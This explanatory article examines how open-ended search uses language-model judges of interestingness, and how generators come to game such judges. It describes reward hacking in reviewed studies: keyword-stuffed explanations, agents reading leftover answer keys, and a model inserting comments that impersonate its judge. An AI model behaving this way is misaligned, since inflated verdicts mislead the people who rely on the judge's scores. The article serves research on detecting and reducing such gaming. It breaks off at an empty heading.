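# Gaming of language-model judges of interestingness and progress

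## Why open-ended search needs a judge of what is interesting

Open-ended search is computer search meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things, with no fixed final goal. An ordinary search for the shortest delivery route ends when the program finds it, but an open-ended search should continue, as biological evolution and human technology have, and produce things nobody asked for, some of which make later discoveries possible. Researchers have applied the idea to simulated robots, to inventing practice tasks for agents (programs that learn to act in an environment) and, more recently, to scientific research.

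An open-ended search produces far more than it can use and has no goal to measure results against, so something else must decide what to keep. Since 2023, several systems have used a large language model as the judge. The model reads about a task, an idea or a result and judges whether it is interesting, novel or a sign of progress, and its verdict determines what the search keeps, discards or pursues next. The search may then drift towards whatever the judge rates highly, a danger called "gaming the judge". Researchers turned to these judges after some thirty years of trying to write a formula for the decision, and the judges' appeal comes mostly from how those formulas failed.

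### Searching with an archive

Most open-ended systems run the same loop. The program proposes something, tries it, and adds it to an archive if it passes some test. It then makes new proposals by varying what is in the archive. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system that writes new training tasks for a simulated robot, compares this process to research. A scientist starts from a few earlier papers, checks a new idea against the literature, and publishes it if it adds something, so that others can build on it. People in the field call an idea used this way a stepping stone. The search is difficult in large part because nobody can tell beforehand which stepping stones will lead to further progress.

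A fixed goal can make this worse. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious move and gets nowhere; the way out begins with pushing them together, which looks like a step back. A program that scores every attempt by its closeness to the goal would throw the push away. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour unlike what has come before. The novelty of an attempt x is its average distance from the k most similar attempts in the archive and the current population:

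ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x, and dist is a measure, chosen by the experimenter, of how much two behaviours differ. An attempt that scores above a threshold enters the archive, so a repeat of it scores lower.

Lehman and Stanley tried this on small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through mazes with dead ends close to the exit. In the harder of their two mazes, a search that rewarded closeness to the exit produced a successful robot in 3 of 40 runs, about as often as a search that gave rewards at random (4 of 40). Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40. It compared robots only by where they ended up. Once the archive held the dead ends, stopping in one of them again earned little reward, so the search spread into the rest of the maze.

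Novelty search depends heavily on dist, the measure of how different two behaviors are. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, two robots in different corners could count as the same, and novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

Novelty search also has no notion of doing a thing well. Quality-diversity search adds one: it fills an archive with good solutions that differ along chosen dimensions. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain with robot design. The user picks a measure of performance, such as speed, and some dimensions of variation, such as height and weight. Cutting each dimension into intervals gives a grid. A first batch of random designs goes into the grid, and then the program repeats a short cycle:

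1. It picks a design from the grid at random and makes an altered copy.
2. It simulates the copy to find its speed, height and weight.
3. It looks at the cell for that height and weight. If the cell is empty, the copy moves in. Otherwise the faster of the two designs stays and the program discards the other.

Each cell holds the best design found so far for its combination of height and weight. A heavy robot that is slower than every light one still survives as long as no other robot in its cell is faster, and its descendants may end up in a different cell.

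A person can name sensible axes for robots, but it is hard to see what the axes would be for a search over every task describable in English. Any axis picked in advance would also limit what the search could count as different.

### Learning progress and the silverware problem

One automatic standard is learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. An agent learns nothing from a task it always fails and has nothing left to learn from one it always completes, so a changing success rate marks the tasks at the edge of its ability. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which introduced language-model judges of interestingness to this field, measures learning progress as the gap between two running averages of the success rate, one of which lags behind the other. A gap in either direction counts, because a falling success rate means that the agent is forgetting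 the task and needs practice. The agent trains more often on tasks with a wide gap.

Selecting tasks by the rise in an agent's success rate accounts for difficulty but doesn't filter out pointless tasks. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is learnable and raises the success rate again, so the agent keeps practicing them. Faldor and colleagues give the example of kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. An agent with a short list of tasks would eventually exhaust the dull ones, but an open-ended environment has an endless supply of near-copies of mastered tasks.

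Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 numerical repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and a large number of tasks the agent could not do. A training schedule based on learning progress correctly ignored the impossible tasks but kept giving weight to the repeats. This shows that learning progress cannot distinguish a repeat from a new skill. Because the experimenters added the repeats themselves, the result does not show how many an agent would meet in a less artificial world.

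Another drawback of learning progress is that it can be measured only after training on a task. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that a search with endless tasks to choose from cannot train on all of them to find out how much each one teaches. The search therefore has to predict how much a task will teach before training on it.

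### Formulas for novelty, and how they fail

Researchers have proposed many other formulas. The simplest counts how often the agent has encountered each thing and treats the rare ones as interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber observe that an agent following this rule in a small world ends up visiting everything equally often and then stops learning, while in a large world the result depends on which things the designer chose to group together. Another rule rewards the agent for finding things it predicts badly. This rule fails in what is known as the noisy TV problem, because it rewards the agent for watching television static, which is unpredictable but contains nothing to learn.

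Lehman and Stanley found a similar weakness in novelty search. When they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could wander off into empty space, success fell to 5 runs in 100. They argue that outside the maze every slightly different heading leads to a new end point and so scores as novel, though the robot has learned nothing about getting round walls. But goal-driven search did no better in the open maze, succeeding in 2 runs in 100. Novelty search also still worked well in the walled maze when the experimenters described each robot by 200 points along its path, which multiplied the ways of being trivially different. Novelty search therefore worked where the surroundings made novelty hard to achieve, because the walls prevented some of the trivial novelty that a judge would otherwise have to reject.

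Zhang and colleagues read this history as a case of Goodhart's law, which they quote in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Distance from earlier behaviour may be a fair sign of originality when nobody has selected for it. Once a search selects for distance, it will favour the easiest ways of being distant, which need not be original. Experimenters who evolve programs know this pattern well. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman et al. compare it to stories in which a genie takes a wish literally.

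More sophisticated measures have a similar problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber has long argued that a thing is interesting to the extent that it lets an observer compress its past experience further, that is, describe the same data more briefly. By this measure, neither static, which never compresses, nor anything already familiar is interesting. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, by Looks, reports a counterexample from Steve Rayhawk. It uses a long string of digits from a good pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short secret number, the seed, into digits that look random. An observer with limited computing power has to store the whole string until the seed is revealed, and can then replace the string with the seed and a copy of the generator. The gain in compression is enormous, and a longer string can make it as large as one likes, but most people would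 find the revelation very dull.

The objection no longer applies if the measure ignores computing time, because the observer could then have found the seed by trying every possibility. But Schmidhuber meant the principle for observers who don't have enough computing time to do that. Looks suggests weighting the data from the start by how much they matter, with high weights for faces and the contents of books and zero for pseudorandom digits. That would work, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

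Definitions of open-endedness have had similar problems. One formal definition requires only that the complexity of what a system produces always eventually exceeds its present level. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) notes that, on some measures of complexity, a program that simply lists all strings of symbols in order qualifies. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) describes a fuller example, a 2019 model by the biologist Arend Hintze. Agents walk over a grid following a list of instructions (left, right, forward) and score more for squares that few others cross. The complexity of the lists, measured by their compressed size, grew exponentially, and so did the differences between runs. Hintze claimed that the model met every requirement for open-ended evolution set out in several earlier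 papers, but granted that the agents' behavior was underwhelming. Taylor disputes that it met his own requirements. In both examples a person set out to satisfy a definition, so neither shows a search finding a loophole, but they make it more plausible that a search would.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer who predicts each new product of a system from the earlier ones. A system is open-ended if it is both novel and learnable to that observer. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error on product T after seeing the first t products. The system is novel if, for every t and every T after it, some later product T′ has a larger expected error ℓ(t, T′). It is learnable if a longer history always reduces the expected error, so that ℓ(t′, T) is smaller in expectation than ℓ(t, T)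 whenever t′ lies between t and T. Television static is not novel, because the observer learns its statistics and then meets nothing new. A television that keeps jumping to random channels fails the learnability condition, since no channel helps to predict the next one.

The observer, however, chooses what counts as an error, and Hughes and colleagues say explicitly that interestingness enters their definition through this choice. A system that produced ever more elaborate table settings could count as open-ended to an observer who cared enough about them. Like the distance in novelty search, the axes in MAP-Elites and the weights that Looks proposed, this choice is a person's judgment of what matters, specified by hand before the search begins.

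### From formulas to language models

*OMNI* starts from the observation that people can recognize what is interesting but cannot write down how they do it. Zhang and colleagues quote Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, "I know it when I see it". A scientist, for example, can often tell that a line of work is promising without being able to give a rule. The paper also assumes that people write constantly about what they find interesting or boring, and that language models learn from enormous quantities of this writing. A model should therefore have learned to recognize what people find interesting, and a prompt should be enough to draw on that ability. OMNI asks a model which tasks people would find interesting to learn next, and uses the answers together with learning progress.

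The proposal answers several of the complaints above. Nobody has to choose axes or weights. A language model can compare a proposed task with a list of earlier ones and flag that the tenth table setting is much like the ninth. It can do this before any training takes place, which gives the search the forecast it needs. The idea has gained support. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning (training by reward), treats a general formal measure of interestingness as an open question and calls language models a particularly promising substitute wherever human knowledge is relevant.

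The idea that language models have learned what people find interesting is still a hypothesis. Hughes and colleagues state as fact that such models "capture human notions of interestingness", but they cite *OMNI* for this, so the two papers are not independent support. The premise about training data is also weaker than it looks, because the data includes both honest writing about what interests people and advertisements and grant applications, which call things novel to promote them. A model could learn to judge how interesting something is, or it could learn how people write when they want something to seem interesting, and it would be hard to tell which from ordinary examples.

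Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the method has worked in practice but doubt how widely it will apply. A machine with a different architecture and different knowledge may not learn most from the same things a person would. Current models also cannot inspect themselves to see what they are close to understanding. It is unclear how well a model could tell a promising avenue from a dead end in fields where people have no intuitions yet. Schmidhuber is not neutral, since he proposed the rival measure. The paper also offers its own forecast, in which the chance of a further gain in compression falls exponentially with the time since the last one. The supporting experiments use three minimal computing systems, a very different setting from choosing tasks for a robot or topics for a research programme.

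Goodhart's law also applies when a language model is the judge, because a search that keeps the items with favorable verdicts turns the verdict from a measure into a target. The model's training data gives some reason to expect sensible verdicts on the kinds of tasks and ideas that people write about, but much less reason to expect them on items that have survived many rounds of selection for favorable verdicts.

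## What counts as gaming a judge

A search that keeps whatever its judge approves will also keep some of the judge's mistakes. A few stray mistakes do little harm. The serious case is a search that drifts towards the mistakes, so that more and more of its output wins approval without deserving it. A search games its judge when three conditions hold:

1. The verdict drives selection.
2. Some feature of the output changes the verdict without changing the property that the judge is there to assess.
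3. The search moves towards that feature because of the verdicts.

Suppose one language model, the generator, writes practice tasks for a kitchen robot, and a second, the judge, chooses among them. The judge tends to favor any task whose description includes the words "a fundamentally new skill". The generator uses previously chosen tasks as examples, so the phrase becomes more common among them and the generator copies it. Eventually most descriptions contain the phrase, but the tasks still have the robot moving cups around.

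A search can game a model only if the model's verdicts affect the search, so a model that only comments on finished results can't be gamed, however easily fooled it is. In OMNI the verdicts do have an effect, because Zhang and colleagues multiply a task's sampling weight by 0.001 if the model calls the task boring, which all but removes it from training. The feature that wins a better verdict must also be irrelevant to what is being judged. A clearer description may win a better verdict because it lets the judge see what is interesting about a task, and that isn't gaming. Finally, the verdicts must have caused the generator to drift toward the feature. A generator that wrote promotional prose from the start, and would have done so under any judge, has not drifted. To show that the verdicts caused the drift, an experimenter needs a control run in which something other than the judge does the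 selecting.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real case in which an automated loop kept rewriting an agent's prompt to raise its scores. One of the judges graded the agent's explanations and gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the loop arrived at a prompt that made the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives figures for what is evidently the same case. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

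Gaming a judge doesn't require intent. As Wahi points out, keeping the high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a search on a judge's weakness, even if no part of the system represents that weakness. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) likewise counts any search process that tends to move towards higher reward as optimization. A capable model might work out what its judge scores highly and write accordingly, which would be worrying in a model, but the archive would fill up with the same material either way.

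### Why the statistics improve

Suppose a search produces 1,000 proposals, 100 of them interesting. Its judge accepts 90% of the interesting proposals and 10% of the dull ones. Then the generator finds a wording that raises the share of dull proposals the judge accepts to 60%. The proposals are otherwise no better or worse.

| | Before the new wording | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting proposals accepted | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
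| Dull proposals accepted | 90 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| All proposals accepted | 180 | 630 |
| Acceptance rate | 18% | 63% |
| Interesting share of what the search keeps | 50% | 14% |

The search still gets its 90 interesting proposals, but a system that trains an agent equally on every accepted task now spends six-sevenths of the training on dull ones. If it also picks stepping stones from the archive at random, six out of seven new proposals start from something dull.

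The system's own records don't show whether the search gamed the judge or the generator really improved, because they only count verdicts. The acceptance rate has more than tripled and the archive grows three and a half times as fast, but a real improvement could have produced exactly the same figures. If about 66% of the generator's proposals were now interesting and the judge had kept its original error rates, the judge would also have accepted 63% of all proposals, and about 95% of the archive would be interesting. A person could easily tell which had happened by reading 50 accepted proposals. About 7 would be interesting if the search had gamed the judge, and about 47 if the generator had really improved.

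Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the same arithmetic as a formula, for judges that mark answers right or wrong. Let a be the share of outputs that are truly good, TPR the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The acceptance rate is

p = a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR

and the judge overstates the quality of the output by

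p − a = (1 − a) · FPR − a · (1 − TPR),

which can never exceed 1 − a. In the example the overstatement grows from 8 percentage points to 53, with a ceiling of 90. A search that produces mostly dull material therefore has the most room for this kind of error, and open-ended searches tend to produce mostly dull material.

### Failures of other components

Several other failures leave a search with good numbers but poor results, and people often call them all cheating. The kitchen robot can illustrate each one.

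| Failure | Invented example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random judge error | The judge calls the same cup-stacking task dull on one reading and interesting on the next. | The judge is unreliable, but no feature of the task causes the error. |
| Exploiting the simulator or a coded check | The robot shakes a drawer until it passes through the cabinet wall, and the program that checks the drawer's position records a success. | The simulated physics or the checking code has a hole. |
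| Altering a resource limit | A training program with ten minutes to run changes its own limit to sixty. | The program could edit a rule that should have bound it. |
| False reporting | An agent runs three trials and writes that it succeeded in twenty. | The record is untrue. |
| Deliberate deception | A model works out that a task is trivial and calls it hard so that the judge will approve it. | The model makes a claim it represents as false, in order to mislead. |

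Random error can ruin a search without any gaming. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same top mark leaves the choice to chance, and the expected quality falls to about 0.74. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the difference explicit by splitting a judge's score into three parts:

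score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's bias depends on features of the text, such as its length. Hacking means the average bias grows as optimization continues. Noise does not steer the search towards any particular kind of text.

Checks written in code can be gamed too. In *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2024) measure how hard a programming puzzle is by letting a language model attempt it 50 times. They note that a puzzle could cheat this measure if its checking code returned "true" at random once in 50 tries, which would make it look extremely hard but solvable. They never saw such a puzzle, but if a search did fill up with them, the flaw would be in the coded check rather than in any judge's opinion.

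*AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes both kinds. Besides the keyword episode, it reports early runs in which agents with file tools worked in folders that still held the outputs of earlier evaluations, so they could read the answer key. A better judge would have helped with the keywords but would not have stopped agents from reading those files. Skalse and colleagues find a similar, older distinction, between gaming a reward and tampering with the process that produces it, somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalize tampering too. The distinction is still useful for deciding which part of a system to repair.

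False reporting also counts as gaming if a judge believes a false report and the search then produces more like it, because all three conditions hold. But an agent that makes up a result on its first attempt has not responded to any selection within that search. Deception is different from both, because calling a model deceptive is a claim about what goes on inside it. An archive full of exaggerated descriptions is weak evidence of deception, since selection alone could have produced them.

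### Reward hacking as a formal idea

The closest formal concept is reward hacking, which Skalse and colleagues were the first to define precisely. They distinguish the true reward from a proxy, the stand-in that the system optimizes. In a judged search the proxy is the verdict. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the reward that it earns on average. The true reward and the proxy are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

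J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

A switch from π to π′ would then look like progress and make things worse.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

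Very few proxies are safe by this standard. If a system can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Randomizing lets the system change these frequencies slightly in any direction, and if the two rewards differ on which changes are improvements, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Other unhackable proxies can exist if the system is restricted to a finite list of policies.

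Language models choose their words at random in this way, so practically any real judge is hackable in principle. This result is of limited use to a designer. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, since the definition ignores whether a search would ever find the bad policy. They also prove their results for small idealized environments with finitely many states and actions.

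*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It starts from a proxy that tracks the true reward under some base policy, as average speed tracks short commutes under ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This threshold is clear, but it misses cases in which approval rises and quality does not change. In the 1,000-proposal example, the generator writes 100 interesting proposals both before and after optimization. The definition does not count this as hacking if the true reward is the number of interesting proposals, but it does if the true reward is their share of the archive, which falls sharply. The three conditions count it as gaming under either measure, because they require only that the search move towards a feature that earns approval for the wrong reason.

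### Does selection invite gaming?

The case for expecting trouble has four premises:

1. The judge makes mistakes that depend on features of what it reads.
2. The generator can produce outputs with those features.
3. Selecting by verdict makes such outputs more common.
4. Nothing outside the loop removes them.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that train language models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. The model learns only from the judge's verdicts, while experimenters use an answer key to count the judge's mistakes. Interestingness has no answer key, so some of the findings below apply to it only by analogy.

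A judge can be gamed only if it makes the right kind of mistake. Wahi notes that a judge that scores everything too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the outputs correctly. Other errors are easier to exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a 2026 paper on training methods) reports that a small judge gave high scores to responses stuffed with brackets and HTML tags, even though it had been given the correct answer. Testing a judge beforehand can also make it seem more reliable than it is. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

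It is less certain whether the generator reaches these mistakes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) took 14 kinds of worthless answer known to fool judges, such as a lone opening brace. The small model they trained produced such answers by itself only 19 times in 174,760, and without help it did not learn to exploit the judge in any of the control runs. The researchers then mixed known amounts of the worthless answers into the model's earlier training material. They measured the exposure of each kind, defined as how often the model produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The model came to exploit its judge in 12 of the main runs. It started with the kind that had the highest exposure in all 12, but with the kind the judge accepted most readily in only 6.

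A judge's worst flaw may thus stay harmless if the generator never finds it. This is less reassuring in open-ended search, for two reasons. First, the search runs for a long time, and a flaw that turns up in one proposal in 1,000 has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 5,000 proposals. Second, an archive can store a single accepted item and repeatedly use it as an example, whereas in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues a flaw needed between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before it became established. Pourcel and colleagues saw something similar with false labels on puzzles, and warn that all forms of AI feedback are vulnerable to it.

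The evidence that selection amplifies mistakes is stronger. Zhou had one model write answers to school mathematics problems, judge them without the answer key, and then train on its own verdicts. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while the true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou replaced the verdicts with the answer key and kept everything else the same, the inflation disappeared, which is good evidence that the verdicts caused it. Selection also amplified mistakes without training. When a judge picked its favorite of 16 programs per problem, it overstated the quality of its picks by 0.59, compared with 0.20 when there was only one program, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

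These effects are not universal. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the gap between verdicts and truth was only about a tenth, and there was no inflation on a set of factual questions that the model mostly got right. With a different family of models, two of five runs did not show the effect. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), picking the judge's favorite from more candidates improved the results. The gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40, as scored by a separate language model. That model may share some of the judge's preferences, but the result is still evidence against the claim that more selection always means more gaming. Much seems to depend on whether the judge can tell good candidates from bad ones for the same question.

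The remaining premise is that nothing outside the loop corrects the drift. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model against a weaker, fixed judge. The reward rose while accuracy fell, and by the time training was 30% complete, the model was inserting comments that impersonated the judge in about 90% of its answers. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Adding a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected the answer kept the judge reliable for much longer. The critic also needed a word limit, because without one it won by writing at length, which the judge favored.

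Many open-ended systems include a check besides the judge, but it helps only if it tests the property being judged. OMNI, for example, also requires learning progress, which excludes tasks the agent can't learn, however the judge rates them. A learnable but uninteresting task, such as rearranging silverware, would still pass.

### Better judges and stronger generators

Gaming may become less of a problem as language models improve, because better judges make fewer mistakes. The standard reply is that generators also improve, and stronger generators find more of the remaining mistakes. The experiments partly support the idea that better judges reduce gaming, but their evidence for the reply is less direct than one might expect.

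Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, paired two small generators with judges of several sizes and measured how much each judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose, on a scale from 0 (no change from the start) to 1 (the judge accepts them all). Against the smaller generator, the rise was smaller for larger judges from the same model family, at 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37 for judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. But results also varied among judges of similar size, from 0.37 to 0.85 for judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three different families. Even with the best judge, the generator's accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve.

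Wang also tested whether the judge's lead over the generator determines how quickly the judge is gamed, and found little support for the idea. A 3-billion-parameter judge with a large lead over a tiny generator was gamed sooner, and to a greater extent, than a 7-billion-parameter judge with a smaller lead over a bigger generator. But both generators were weak, 12 pairings were too few to separate the explanations formally, and the work is a single-author preprint for which an AI agent ran the experiments. It also provides little evidence about generators clearly more capable than their judges. Kenton and colleagues studied that situation and found that handicapping the judge further made the hacking faster.

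The best evidence for the reply comes from cases where one model both writes and judges, so upgrading it strengthens both the writer and the judge. Zhou ran the self-training loop with models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The share of wrong answers that the original judge accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion model, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion model. The 8-billion model was the strictest judge at first and the most lenient by the end. A 14-billion judge that had played no part in training the 4-billion model still accepted 77% of its wrong answers.

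A judge that makes fewer mistakes in static tests can also be easier to game. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that had an accuracy of 0.979 in static tests with the model it was built from, which scored 0.933. On hard problems, the generator learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, and the other did so on 13%. A test on ordinary answers would hardly detect this difference, because they are almost never just a brace.

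## How OMNI and OMNI-EPIC judge interestingness

The judges in those experiments mostly marked answers as right or wrong. OMNI's judge decides something vaguer, which tasks people would find interesting for an agent to learn next, and the system allocates training time directly from its verdicts. The judge sorted a fixed list of tasks in the first version of OMNI, but in OMNI-EPIC it evaluates tasks written by a language model in another part of the system.

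### From success rates to training time

OMNI trains one agent on many tasks and regularly adjusts how often the agent practices each of them. With a fixed list, an adjustment has five steps:

1. The system tests the agent on every task and corrects the success rates for luck. If the agent succeeds at a rate t and random actions succeed at a rate r, the corrected rate is (t − r)/(1 − r).
2. It updates the two running averages behind learning progress. The first moves a tenth of the way towards the new corrected rate, and the second moves a tenth of the way towards the first.
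3. It sets each task's weight from its learning progress, the gap between the two averages.
4. A prompted language model, the model of interestingness, sorts the tasks into interesting and boring. The system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.
5. It normalizes the weights, dividing each by their sum, to get the probability of practicing each task.

Before measuring the gap in step 3, the system passes both averages through a function that stretches the low end of the scale:

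f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

This turns 0.1 into 0.5 and 0.2 into about 0.69. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore counts about thirteen times as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, which steers practice towards skills the agent has only begun to learn.

Suppose three tasks have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 based on their learning progress, and the model labels the second one boring.

| Task | Weight before the verdict | Weight after it | Share of practice | Share if the model had called the second task interesting |
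|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 71.4% | 50% |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.04% | 30% |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 28.6% | 20% |

In 10,000 rounds of practice, the agent would get the second task about 4 times, compared with 3,000 times under the opposite verdict. No realistic difference in learning progress could offset a factor that large.

The system first adds the task with the highest success rate, say collecting wood, to the interesting list without consulting the model. It then shows the model that list as the agent's existing skills and asks which of the remaining tasks are boring by comparison. The model might reject collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood. The system then adds the most successful task still unlabeled, say placing a table, to the interesting list and asks again, repeating until every task has a label. The model can therefore only reject tasks, and any task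 it hasn't rejected by the time the system reaches it counts as interesting.

Zhang and colleagues also stored the model's answers and reused them whenever the same prompt came up, including in other runs. This saved money, but a mistaken answer recurs in every run that reaches the same prompt, so repeating the experiment doesn't average the mistake out.

### OMNI's results

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with two simpler schedules, one that picks tasks uniformly at random and one that uses learning progress without a judge. They ran each schedule ten times, with different random seeds, in each of three simulated worlds. Crafter, the simplified Minecraft, had no hunger or enemies in these experiments. BabyAI is a small grid of rooms in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". AI2-THOR is a realistic three-dimensional kitchen. The table gives the median number of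 tasks the agent learned. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or at least 60% of the time in AI2-THOR.

| World | Available tasks | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 15 interesting, 90 boring, 1,023 out of reach | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

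In Crafter, OMNI's agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, while the agent that used only learning progress learned 9. OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46, although it hardly ever practiced them directly. This is probably because Crafter's tasks build on each other. An agent learning to make advanced tools has to gather the same materials many times, so it learns "collect 5 wood" without being assigned that task.

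In Crafter, the experimenters created the boring tasks as numerical repeats of interesting ones, and the three worked examples in the judge's prompt followed the same rule. One example, for an agent that can collect wood, marks collecting two or three pieces as not interesting. GPT-3, the judge in Crafter, therefore only had to extend the pattern in its prompt to other materials and tools, which is much easier than recognizing what is interesting without help.

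Two other comparisons help show how much the judge contributed. In the first, Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with an oracle, a hand-written judge that gives the 15 interesting tasks full weight and everything else 0.001. They wrote a similar oracle for BabyAI, where it favored tasks with a single instruction. OMNI did about as well as the oracle in both worlds, and only one of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-3 and GPT-4 (the judge in BabyAI) thus reproduced the experimenters' classification closely enough for training. No independent group sorted the tasks, so the comparison can't show whether other people would have agreed with that classification.

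In the second comparison, a much simpler program replaced the language model as judge. It converted each task description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, grouped similar descriptions, and treated tasks in the same group as repeats. This program did as well as the language model when the only boring tasks were numerical repeats. It did worse when the experimenters added compound tasks such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", probably because it treated longer descriptions as new even if the agent already had both skills. The language model was better at spotting these tasks, so the results with compound tasks are stronger evidence for OMNI's central idea than the main Crafter result.

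The AI2-THOR test had no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed new ones after reading which tasks the agent could and couldn't do, and it also wrote the conditions that a program used to check for success. The two other schedules received randomly generated tasks, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Most of these were too hard for the agent. The gap between 2 tasks and 13 shows that GPT-4 proposed far more learnable tasks than random generation did, but it is little evidence of whether they were more interesting.

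### A mistake about synonyms

OMNI's judge made its clearest error in another variation on Crafter that added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms boring, but this agent had no prior knowledge of language and had to learn each phrase separately. OMNI's agent learned 307 tasks in this setting, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone, while the oracle's agent learned 389. When Zhang and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that the agent didn't understand synonyms, GPT-3's verdicts changed and the total rose to 393.

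It is debatable whether GPT-3 made a mistake. Few people would find gathering wood an interesting new challenge after collecting it, and the paper's main text presents synonyms as boring tasks. The oracle counted them as interesting because practicing them helped this particular agent. What was useful for the agent to learn therefore differed from what people would find interesting, a difficulty that Herrmann and Schmidhuber expected with machines unlike ourselves. A person had to notice the difference and rewrite the prompt. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also changed their verdicts when given the agent's different success rates on the synonyms, so better information might sometimes correct such errors automatically.

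The synonym error meets two of the three conditions for gaming. The verdicts determined what the agent practiced, and the wording of a task changed its verdict without changing how useful the task was. But the wording could not drift toward what the judge favored, because the experimenters had written every task name in the fixed lists before training began. The agent could influence which skills appeared in the prompt by learning them, but its reward came from completing tasks and did not depend on the judge's verdicts. In AI2-THOR, a language model wrote the tasks, but no second model reviewed them.

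Zhang and colleagues predicted, citing Goodhart's law, that any model will reveal pathologies once a system optimizes against it. In their example, fine-tuning a task generator (training it further) to produce tasks that the model of interestingness rates as interesting might eventually make the model a poor guide to what is interesting. They proposed updating the model with human feedback to correct this. Their experiments couldn't test the prediction because none of them trained a generator on a judge's verdicts.

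### How OMNI-EPIC adds a generator

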